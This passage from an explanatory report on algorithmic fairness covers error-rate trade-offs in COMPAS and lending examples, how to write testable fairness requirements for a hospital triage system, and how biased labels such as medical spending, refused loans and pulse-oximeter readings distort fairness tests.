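In answering Northpointe, the reporters mixed up two of the rates. They described the 45 per cent as the share of Black defendants rated higher-risk whom the tool had misclassified, but that share was 37 per cent (805 of 2,174). The same share for white defendants was higher, at 41 per cent.

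Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake in the data. The reporters had dropped people whom they could not follow for two years, but only if those people had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Removing them lowers the predictive values to 55 per cent for Black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

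### How close a system can get

The theorems do not imply that improving one measure always makes another worse. Suppose the lender finds better data on group B and learns to recognise 60 of the 120 good borrowers it now refuses. B's true positive rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the same as A's. Its predictive value rises from 88.9 to 90 per cent and its approval rate from 54 to 60 per cent, so the gaps between the groups shrink on all three measures. B's false positive rate stays at 15 per cent, so the gap on that measure does not grow.

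Nor does anyone normally demand exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what becomes possible if testers accept a small difference on each measure. For false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy they found an exact answer. If the tolerance is *γ* and the base rates differ by *ε*, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the three requirements is:

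4*γ*/*ε* − 4*γ*²/*ε*²

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this comes to 75 per cent. But accuracy is easy to equalise. If predictive value is equalised instead, the requirement has no such simple formula and can be much stricter.

The base rates of the lender's two groups also differ by 20 points. If the lender keeps its decisions about group A unchanged, no model for group B can come within 5 points of A on true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value at once. In the best case, the lender would approve 95 per cent of B's good borrowers and 25 per cent of its defaulters, and B's predictive value would still be 7 points too low.

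With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender can pass with its existing model by also approving 35 people picked at random from the 140 in group B who scored 40 per cent. B's true positive rate becomes 82 per cent, its false positive rate 20 per cent and its predictive value 86 per cent. But 21 of those 35 people would default. The lender has to make these loans because B's low false positive rate counts as a disparity under the test.

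Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, including Taiwanese loans, Ukrainian school exams and diabetes records from Bangladesh. They fixed mistakes at 30 per cent of the people selected and asked whether any selection could roughly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values between groups. In 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic, at least one size of selection worked. Every size worked for Taiwanese men and women, whose default rates were 24 and 21 per cent. In the diabetes data, 90 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men had the disease, and only selections of 5 to 10 per cent of patients worked.

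This evidence is weaker than it looks from the count, because the search used the true outcomes to pick people, and a lender has to decide before it knows who will repay. Bell and colleagues showed that fair selections exist, but not how to train a model to find them.

### When error rates mislead

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates are often the wrong thing to equalise, because they reveal little about whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard. The exact choice of threshold affects only the cases close to it, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people whom any sensible threshold would approve or refuse. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

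The lender applies one threshold to calibrated scores, yet it refuses good borrowers in group B twice as often because more of them have middling scores. If an advertising campaign brought in 200 new applicants from B who all scored 95 per cent, B's true positive rate (the share of its good borrowers who are approved) would rise from 80 to 85 per cent, even though the lender would have treated nobody differently.

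The measures can conflict even when groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at high risk. Applying a single threshold to both groups gave that group a higher false positive rate.

They instead favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying one threshold to everybody. A tester can check this with *marginal outcome fairness*. This test, described in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022), requires people who score exactly at the threshold to have the outcome equally often in each group. The lender passes because its scores are calibrated.

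This standard sometimes requires a model to use a protected characteristic. Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at about the same rate, but men and women with the same score did not. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A court that applied one threshold to those scores would therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

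However, a single threshold does not guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant, in a place where 20 per cent of each racial group would reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent but gives every white defendant a score of 20 per cent, then detains anyone above 30 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black defendants. To catch this, a tester has to check whether the developer ignored information that would have separated people within a group by risk.

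*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a system departs from judging everyone by a single standard of true risk. It proves that, within a margin, more accurate systems depart less from that standard when the data meet certain conditions.

A good borrower in group B has a real complaint about facing twice the risk of refusal, especially when the lender could have collected the data that would have distinguished that borrower from a bad risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore go too far when they conclude that error rates are poor measures for detecting discrimination.

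### What fairness costs

A decision-maker that wants both accuracy and equality can compare rules on a Pareto frontier, the set of rules that nobody can improve on one count without making them worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, compute it in four steps:

1. Estimate how the chance of the outcome is distributed in each group.
2. List many possible thresholds for each group, and pair them up in every combination.
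3. For each combination, work out the benefit to the decision-maker and the size of the gap between groups.
4. Discard every combination that another one beats on one count and at least equals on the other.

In one example with two invented groups, this meant comparing four million rules.

Every rule on the frontier can be proved to apply a separate threshold to each group, whichever technique the developer uses. Leaving out the protected characteristic does not necessarily prevent this. On American census data, an algorithm without that characteristic still approximated separate thresholds for the two groups, because other inputs stood in for it. An existing system can also be compared with the frontier, which matters where a court asks whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. But the proof covers one fairness measure at a time, so it does not extend to equalized odds. Better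 data can also move the whole frontier.

The loss from requiring equality varies a great deal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated it for Broward County, using their own risk model and assuming that judges detain 30 per cent of defendants. They compared each fairness rule with the rule that would prevent the most violent crime.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
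|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Ignoring these requirements also does harm. The rule that prevents the most crime would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, compared with 14 per cent of such white defendants.

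Other researchers have found almost no trade-off. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied four public-policy problems and, as Bell and colleagues report, equalised false negative rates without lowering predictive value. They suggest this was possible because the programmes could select only a limited number of people. This is plausible, because when many people have similar scores near the cut-off, swapping some of them changes the group totals but hardly affects how many selections are correct. The result is less reassuring for a bank that lends to most applicants, or for a court that detains almost a third of defendants.

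### Levelling down

The cheapest way to close a gap may be to treat the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a lender gains £1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses £3,000 on each default, so it makes money on average by approving anyone whose chance of repayment is above 75 per cent. It can make true positive rates equal, or nearly equal, in two ways.

| Rule | Good borrowers approved in A | Good borrowers approved in B | Profit |
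|---|---|---|---|
| Approve scores of 80% or more in both groups | 90% | 80% | £840,000 |
| Also refuse 100 of the 140 people in A who score 80%, at random | 80% | 80% | £820,000 |
| Instead, also approve everyone in B who scores 40% | 90% | 89% | £644,000 |

The second rule costs the lender only £20,000 and satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But it takes loans away from 80 people in group A who would have repaid them, and helps no one in group B. A lender looking for the cheapest way to pass the test would choose it. The third rule helps 56 good borrowers in B, but it also gives loans to 84 people who would default, incurring fees and damaging their credit records. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that, through such effects, enforcing parity can harm every group, including the one it is meant to protect.

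Wilms and Heitz found a more extreme version in a simulation loosely matching a medical treatment that saves sick patients but causes severe side effects in healthy ones. When they required a small gap in average benefit between groups, most of the frontier consisted of rules that treated the *least* suitable patients in one group. These rules kept the gap small by giving the treatment to people it would probably harm.

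One remedy is to change what the test rewards. Under the maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, a rule is better if the worst-off group does better. Refusing people in group A would then not improve the lender's result, because group B's rate would still be 80 per cent. Another principle, sufficientarianism, requires every group to reach a minimum level. Helping group B would still have a cost under either principle, but a lender could no longer pass the test without helping anyone.

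### Who should choose the measure, and on what grounds?

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure. Chouldechova says that fairness is an ethical and social concept, not a statistical one, and examines how predictions affect people. If a higher-risk label adds time to a sentence, the average gap in sentence length between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. With ProPublica's figures and an extra year for the label, the gap is about two and a half months.

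The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica interviewed, similarly said that a system may look unbiased to the person passing sentence but biased to the defendant. A judge wants to know how far to trust a high score, which depends on its predictive value, while a defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with the false positive rate, the chance of getting a high score anyway.

Corbett-Davies and Goel propose that policymakers derive the threshold from the costs and benefits of each decision. They accept that one threshold may not suit every case, for example if detention does more social harm in one community than in another, or if different lending standards would improve the distribution of wealth over time. Their approach makes these judgements explicit, but someone still has to decide how much a wrongful detention or refusal counts. Bell and colleagues propose that stakeholders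 and subject experts agree in advance on how large a gap is acceptable.

Surveys can show what the public thinks, but the answers depend heavily on what respondents know. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction systems. Respondents preferred equal accuracy for two racial groups when they had no information about how well separate models worked for each group. When they learned that the separate models differed in accuracy, they tended to rate a system as fairer if it kept that difference. The researchers recruited mainly through a university and data-science groups, so the respondents were hardly typical of patients.

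The people affected by a system's errors have the strongest claim to a say in which measure it should meet, but they are rarely the ones who build or buy it. A public body such as Amsterdam's city government, which had to choose a measure for its welfare algorithm, can at least be made to defend its choice to voters. Loan applicants have no similar power over a private lender, so there is a stronger case for a regulator to set the measure for lenders. In both cases, whoever chooses the measure should do so before seeing the results, because when base rates differ between groups, a developer who sees the results first can often find a measure that the system passes.

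## How can fairness be written as a requirement that a system can fail?

Besides choosing a fairness measure, an organisation needs to write a rule that a system can break. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background", a rule that no system could clearly break. A tester cannot tell whether "fairly" refers to approval rates, error rates or something else. "Financial background" might mean income, which a lender has good reason to consider, or place of residence, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

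One recommendation is that a fairness requirement name four things: the people it protects, the characteristics that should not affect the decision, any inputs that are justified even if they disadvantage a group, and the fairness measure. A driving-licence authority, for example, may justifiably consider eyesight even though this excludes blind applicants. Naming these four things is a big improvement, but a tester can declare that a system has failed only if the requirement also specifies a limit on the gap between groups, a way to establish the truth, a standard of confidence and a consequence for failing.

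### From a harm to a test

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort emergency patients by urgency, and its doctors worry that the software will leave seriously ill women in the waiting room. The hospital has to settle eight things: the decision and the people affected, the harmful error, the groups, the measure, the largest tolerated gap, the reference for the truth, the confidence required, and what happens on failure. The result might read:

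> Among adults who walk into the emergency department and whom a panel of three emergency doctors rates as urgent, the system's undertriage rate for women may be at most two percentage points above its rate for men, and neither rate may exceed 12 per cent. Both limits apply to the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the system breaches either limit, the hospital will not use it until it meets both on new patients.

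The restriction to people who walk in matters because most ambulance patients are easy to recognise as urgent. Suppose the system misses 14 per cent of urgent women who walk in and 10 per cent of urgent men who walk in, but no urgent patients who come by ambulance. If half of the urgent patients of each sex come by ambulance, including them cuts the gap from four percentage points to two.

The requirement should also cover everything that shapes the decision, not just one model. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that checks new customers for money-laundering risk. The law allows that check to use nationality and place of birth. If the bank then feeds the risk score into a second model that sets credit limits, nationality can affect the limit even though the second model's data doesn't include it.

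The limit on the gap protects only women. Without the 12 per cent ceiling, the hospital could pass by missing more men who need urgent care. Even with the ceiling, a system that rated every patient urgent would pass, because it would never undertriage anyone. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

A tolerance of two percentage points is easier to judge as a number of patients. If 5,000 women who need urgent care arrive each year, this tolerance allows the system to miss up to 100 more of them than it would at the rate for men. Doctors and patients may decide that this is too many.

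The panel's ratings count as the correct answers, so the doctors should work from the full record, including later test results, without seeing the system's rating. If the hospital used the triage nurses' original ratings instead, a system that copied the nurses could pass even if they tended to underrate women's pain. Panels make mistakes too, and ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, warns against assuming that human labels are high quality. It suggests measuring how often people who label the same case agree.

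The confidence clause determines who benefits from weak evidence. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. Three invented tests show its effect:

| Urgent patients tested | Women missed | Men missed | Gap in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 women, 200 men | 15% | 9% | 6 | −0.3 to 12.3 | Fail |
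| 2,000 women, 2,000 men | 10% | 9% | 1 | −0.8 to 2.8 | Fail |
| 8,000 women, 8,000 men | 10% | 9% | 1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | Pass |

A hospital that asked only for "no statistically significant difference" would accept the system in the first row, because the interval includes zero. Under that rule, a developer could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer patients. The upper-end rule instead requires the developer to show that a gap of more than two points is unlikely, though this takes many patients. The system in the last row passes even though it probably misses women slightly more often, because the hospital has decided to tolerate a gap of that size.

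The last clause commits the hospital before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date. It requires records from new patients because a developer who keeps adjusting a system until it passes on the same records may only have fitted it to those records.

The same eight choices can make the vague loan requirement testable:

| Choice | Loan requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision and people | Approval or refusal of personal loans, including any fixed rules applied before scoring, for every adult who applies |
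| Harmful error | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Groups | Women and men, with a separate comparison for each ethnic group |
| Measure | False negative rate |
| Largest gap | Three percentage points |
| Reference for the truth | Repayment over two years, including by a random sample of low-scoring applicants who receive loans for the test |
| Confidence | Upper end of a 95 per cent interval |
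| On failure | The lender keeps its existing process and tests any revised model on new applicants |

### Comparing the system with current staff

The hospital also has to compare the panel's ratings with the decisions nurses make now on the same patients, because a fixed limit doesn't show whether patients would be better off with the system.

Suppose nurses undertriage 16 per cent of urgent women and 11 per cent of urgent men, while the system undertriages 13 and 10 per cent. The system fails the requirement, but rejecting it would leave more urgent patients of both sexes waiting. If nurses instead undertriaged only 6 per cent of urgent women and 5 per cent of urgent men, a system that undertriaged 10 and 9 per cent could pass while making care worse for urgent patients of both sexes.

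However, the baseline should not replace the fixed limit. If a system only had to match the nurses in the first case, the hospital would be accepting a five-point gap. A better approach is to decide in advance that a system may enter a supervised pilot if it fails the limit but clearly outperforms the nurses for both groups. The pilot should compare nurses who use the system with nurses who do not, because nurses may overrule good advice or follow bad advice.

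### Assurance cases

Passing the test does not prove that the system is fair to women, because the test depends on assumptions about the panel, the records and future patients. An assurance case sets these out as a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to known reasons for doubt. Safety engineers use the same kind of argument in hazardous industries such as offshore oil. A fragment for the triage system might look like this:

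| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At this hospital, the system's undertriage rate for women who walk in is no more than two points above its rate for men. |
| Argument | The gap was below two points among last year's patients, and next year's patients will be similar. |
| Evidence | In a test on 8,000 urgent women and 8,000 urgent men, the gap was 1 point, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.9. |
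| Reason for doubt | The panel relied on nurses' notes. If nurses recorded women's symptoms less fully, the panel may have rated some urgent women as non-urgent, and the test would have left them out. |
| Further evidence needed | Among patients whom the panel rated as non-urgent, the share of women and of men who returned with an emergency within three days. |

If many more women than men came back, the hospital would have reason to withdraw the claim, even though the system had passed its test. Another doubt might be about the argument rather than the evidence. For example, if a nearby maternity unit closed, next year's patients would no longer resemble last year's.

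Developers often have an interest in getting a system approved, so they may list only the doubts they can answer. People outside the project, preferably including clinicians who will use the system, should therefore be able to add others.

### Fixing the test in advance

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 fairness measures proposed by AI experts. A developer who has seen the results can choose among these measures and also vary the groups, the age range and the period covered. Suppose a system is unfair enough that it should fail every check, but it has a 5 per cent chance of passing each one by luck. With 20 independent checks, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real checks on the same patients overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

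The tolerance is just as easy to adjust. In the test on 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the upper end of the interval was 2.8 points. Anyone who knew that figure could argue that three points had always been a sensible limit, and would be hard to prove wrong.

The hospital should therefore date the requirement and file it with someone outside the project, along with rules for excluding patients and handling incomplete records. Testers should still look for unexpected problems, such as a high miss rate among older women. The hospital can delay a system because of an unplanned analysis, but it should not use one to approve a system that has failed the planned test.

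### How developers and the public choose

Many developers do not set a fairness requirement. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Only three used explicit fairness measures. Twelve did little or no fairness evaluation, and eleven relied on general performance figures such as accuracy (the categories overlap). One practitioner said that a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent.

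Ten of the 26 said they had no official documentation of fairness requirements. Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. One developer explained that "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". A data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless it was explicitly a product requirement.

These interviews suggest that a written requirement could change what developers do, but they cannot show how common the problem is in banks or hospitals. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and 20 of the 26 interviewees had five years' experience or less. Many worked in fields such as computer vision and telecommunications. But the recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the sample was not limited to people who already cared about it.

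People without AI expertise set stricter and more varied fairness requirements when Luo and colleagues asked them to assess a credit-rating model. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the answers of 26. Each participant spent nearly two hours on the study, using a tool that showed the model's predictions for 200 applicants from a German dataset. They chose which characteristics to check, how to measure fairness for each, and how much unfairness to accept.

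Participants selected six characteristics on average. Sex and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 participants each, but 15 wanted to check for unfairness linked to whether an applicant had a telephone listed. Twenty participants used different measures for different characteristics. The most popular measure, with 31 of 128 choices, was whether a decision would stay the same if only one detail about the applicant changed. Luo and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but it is closer to a simple counterfactual test than to the causal measure of the same name. Nobody chose demographic parity, the measure behind the four-fifths rule.

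For some of the most common pairings of a characteristic and a measure, participants accepted average deviations of 3.2 to 6 per cent, whereas experts often allow 10 or 20 per cent. The participants' strictness is hard to interpret because they did not have to weigh it against extra defaults or refusals. A test on 200 applicants is also too small to distinguish a three-point gap from chance.

There were only 30 recruits, of whom 29 had a university degree and 19 were in their twenties. The researchers also excluded four people who thought that a model should just judge each applicant's ability to repay, so the results describe people who already accepted that fairness depends on outcomes and don't show how many others would. Even so, the telephone example suggests that lenders should ask applicants which inputs seem unfair before deciding what to test.

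### What the standards require

Standards bodies have begun to tell organisations how to write fairness requirements, but they largely leave the choice of limits to the organisations. ISO/IEC published the first edition of its specification, TS 12791, in October 2024. The final draft, from June of that year, requires organisations to decide on tolerances for how often a system gives correct results. They must do this before evaluating the system, and must justify their criteria in writing. The criteria must be testable, and any that concern a system's outputs must be numerical. The draft gives a maximum false positive or false negative rate as an example.

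If results differ between groups, the organisation must explain the difference and make the information available to relevant stakeholders. But the draft's acceptance criteria set no maximum gap, so a hospital could allow a gap of ten points if it documented its reasons. The specification covers only systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, not other uses such as generating text.

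*Standardised bias?*, a critique of the European standards process, points out that TS 12791 also has less standing than a full standard. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have adopted it, but the Estonian standards catalogue does not link their version to any EU directive or regulation.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) published its own standard, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025, and it remains active. It includes criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, guidance on stating where developers have validated an algorithm for use, and suggestions for preventing users from misreading the algorithm's results. The IEEE working group says the standard centres on a "bias profile", a record of an organisation's decisions about bias over a system's life. IEEE's summary mentions no numerical limit on disparities.

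The draft European standard, prEN 18283, could matter more because CEN-CENELEC are developing it to support the EU's AI Act. *Analyzing the baseline for harmonized standards*, a review of existing standards, finds that the Act's requirements are not clearly linked to specific measures or methods. The new standard is meant to define measures and requirements for managing bias. It was still a draft in late 2026. DIN, the German standards body, dates the current version to November in its catalogue entry, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026).

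According to DIN's summary, the draft standard prEN 18283 covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording appears to give the companies that build and use a system considerable influence over which disparities count as a problem. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful public consultation. If prEN 18283 skips the vote, they will not address comments from the consultation, including any objections to this wording, until the next version.

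## What if the records used as the truth are themselves biased?

Most fairness measures compare a system's decisions with a label, the recorded outcome that testers treat as the truth. If the label is wrong more often for one group than for another, a system can score well on these measures and still be unfair.

Suppose a hospital tests its triage software against the urgency ratings that nurses gave past patients. Those patients included 1,000 women and 1,000 men who needed urgent care, but the nurses rated only 800 of the women and 900 of the men as urgent. The software picks out 720 of those 800 women and 810 of those 900 men, and none of the patients whom the nurses underrated. Its true positive rate is 90 per cent for both sexes when measured against the nurses' ratings, but 72 per cent for women and 81 per cent for men when measured against the patients' real condition. Matching the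 ratings more closely would not close this gap, because even a perfect copy of them would miss 200 women and 100 men. An assessor needs other evidence of how ill the patients were to discover the gap.

### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many organisations use commercial software to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

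*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

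The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Judged against actual spending, it was well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. Anyone comparing selection rates would even have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, who made up 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically.

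The researchers instead compared the health of patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

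This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Giving the model more data could have made the bias worse. For example, adding the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic might improve predictions of spending, but only by lowering the scores of sick people who find it hard to get care.

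To estimate how many Black patients had lost out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real model achieved this figure, because the simulation used health data that a hospital would not have when it chose patients. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted, and the Black share varied less between these models than it did in the simulation.

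| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending, on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could have defended any of these labels as reasonable, yet the choice nearly doubled the Black share of the top group.

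Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced the spending label with an index that combined health and spending, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

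An assessor can apply the same method to other systems by checking each against several labels. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, recommends first defining the problem the algorithm is meant to solve, which gives the assessor something to compare the labels with. The main difficulty is getting the data. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records linked to insurance claims, which many software companies do not have.

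Comparing labels shows how much the choice of label matters, but not which one is right. Total spending would be an easier label to defend if the programme existed only to save money. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, so a hospital that uses any of them assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### Refused applicants

Lenders have a different problem, which is that many applicants have no label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only 44.9 per cent led to a loan, so most had no label. Welfare offices have the same problem when they can detect fraud only among the claimants they investigate.

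This problem does not affect demographic parity, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but it does affect the true positive rate. The lender in the earlier example approved 720 of the 800 good borrowers in group A and 480 of the 600 in group B. From its own records, the lender would calculate a true positive rate of 100 per cent for both groups, because the only good borrowers it knows about are those it lent to.

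Testing a new model on existing borrowers can also mislead a lender. Coston and colleagues showed this by creating artificial loan decisions and defaults that followed patterns in the bank's data, so that they knew the outcome for every applicant. With every method they tried, testing models only on applicants who had received loans made the difference in predicted risk between people from disadvantaged areas and everyone else look smaller than it was.

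The cheapest remedy is reject inference, in which the lender uses the records of approved borrowers to estimate what refused applicants would have done. Coston and colleagues' version assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. This fails if a loan officer turned people down for reasons not recorded in the file. It also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan, which fails if the lender used a knockout rule like Earnest's bar on people without a green card.

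A lender can learn how applicants it would normally reject would repay by approving some applicants at random. The fintech company Monedo did this with 1,967 microloans in Spain, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results. Of the borrowers approved at random, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39 per cent of those Monedo accepted in the normal way.

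The random loans also let the researchers check other ways of testing a model. When they used only normally accepted borrowers to predict the share of bad loans a model would approve, they were typically wrong by 3.6 percentage points. The error fell to 1.3 points when they added refused applicants and repeatedly filled in their missing outcomes, using probabilities from an existing score. But they measured accuracy and profit, not gaps between groups. If the existing score underrates one group, this method carries the same bias into a fairness test.

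Random approval is expensive. About 1,300 of the borrowers Monedo approved at random fell into arrears, roughly 530 more than if they had done so at the same rate as its usual customers. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such samples very costly, because the lender has to approve high-risk people it would normally refuse.

A smaller sample may be enough for a rough answer. The lender with two groups could approve one in ten of the people it now refuses, or 22 in group A and 46 in group B. If 8 and 12 of them repaid, it would multiply by ten to estimate that it had been refusing 80 good borrowers in A and 120 in B. That gives the correct true positive rates of 90 and 80 per cent. If the lender gains £1,000 on each good loan and loses £3,000 on each default, the test costs £124,000, or about 15 per cent of its £840,000 profit. The 48 people who default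 are also harmed. The estimate is still rough, because if 16 people in B happened to repay instead of 12, the lender would put B's rate at 75 per cent. The sample also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

A lender that will not make such loans can work out how wrong its figures might be. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends assuming a limit on how far refused applicants differ from approved ones with the same recorded details, then reporting the full range of results that limit allows. Suppose the lender's model estimates that 36 per cent of people refused in A would have repaid, and 26 per cent of those refused in B.

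| Assumption about refused applicants | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77–100% | 51–100% |
| Both estimates are right to within 15 points | 87–94% | 72–90% |
| Both estimates are right to within 10 points | 88–93% | 74–87% |

Good borrowers in B are certainly worse off if the estimates are within 10 points of the truth, but if the estimates could be wrong by 15 points, the ranges overlap and the lender cannot tell whether those borrowers are worse off. These calculations are easy, but the lender cannot determine from its records which error limit is realistic.

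### Instruments that are less accurate for some patients

A measurement can look objective and still be wrong more often for one group. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines light through it to estimate the blood's oxygen level. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices are less accurate on darker skin, where they can give a reassuring reading for a patient who is short of oxygen. Sjoding and colleagues reported racial bias in pulse oximetry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth compares this bias to the poor performance of facial recognition systems trained on too narrow a range of people.

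Suppose a hospital labels patients as urgent if their oxygen reading is below 92 per cent. A dark-skinned patient whose true level is 89 per cent might get a reading of 93, so the hospital labels the patient "non-urgent". The triage software uses the same reading and also rates the patient as non-urgent, so a test that compares its ratings with the hospital's labels counts this dangerous mistake as a correct prediction.

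The assessor can work out how much this might matter. Suppose 100 dark-skinned and 100 light-skinned patients really have oxygen levels below 92 per cent, and the oximeter detects 80 of the first group and 96 of the second. The software flags 76 of the 80 and 91 of the 96, so its apparent true positive rate is about 95 per cent in both groups. The real rate for dark-skinned patients could be anywhere from 76 to 96 per cent, depending on how many of the 20 undetected patients the software flagged for other reasons. For light-skinned patients, the range is 91 to 95 per cent. The real rate is more likely to be near the lower end of the range in both groups, because the software relied partly on the same misleading readings.

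To find out how many patients the oximeter misses, the hospital needs a more direct measurement, such as a blood sample from an artery. Taking one is painful and needs trained staff. Doctors mostly order these tests for sicker patients, so existing results may not represent the people in a waiting room. Comparing oximeter readings with blood tests can show how often the oximeter is wrong, but it can't identify which past patients were misjudged among those who had no blood test. Retraining the software on better labels would only partly help, because it would still receive faulty readings from new patients.

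### Labels that record someone's opinion

Like Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, triage algorithms often learn from subjective labels, in this case nurses' judgements made quickly and with incomplete information. Comparing the average urgency ratings of women and men cannot show whether nurses underrate the urgency of women's cases, because the two groups may arrive with different illnesses.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this problem in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. They compared each patient with an invented patient who was identical except for sex. They used language models to study nurses' records, not to triage patients. Their main data came from 144,888 adult visits to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021.

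1. They trained a language model on half of the visits to predict the nurse's rating from the patient's details and notes.
2. A second language model rewrote the records of the other half, changing the patient's sex and any gendered wording but leaving the medical content alone.
3. The first model rated both versions of each record, and the researchers compared the results.

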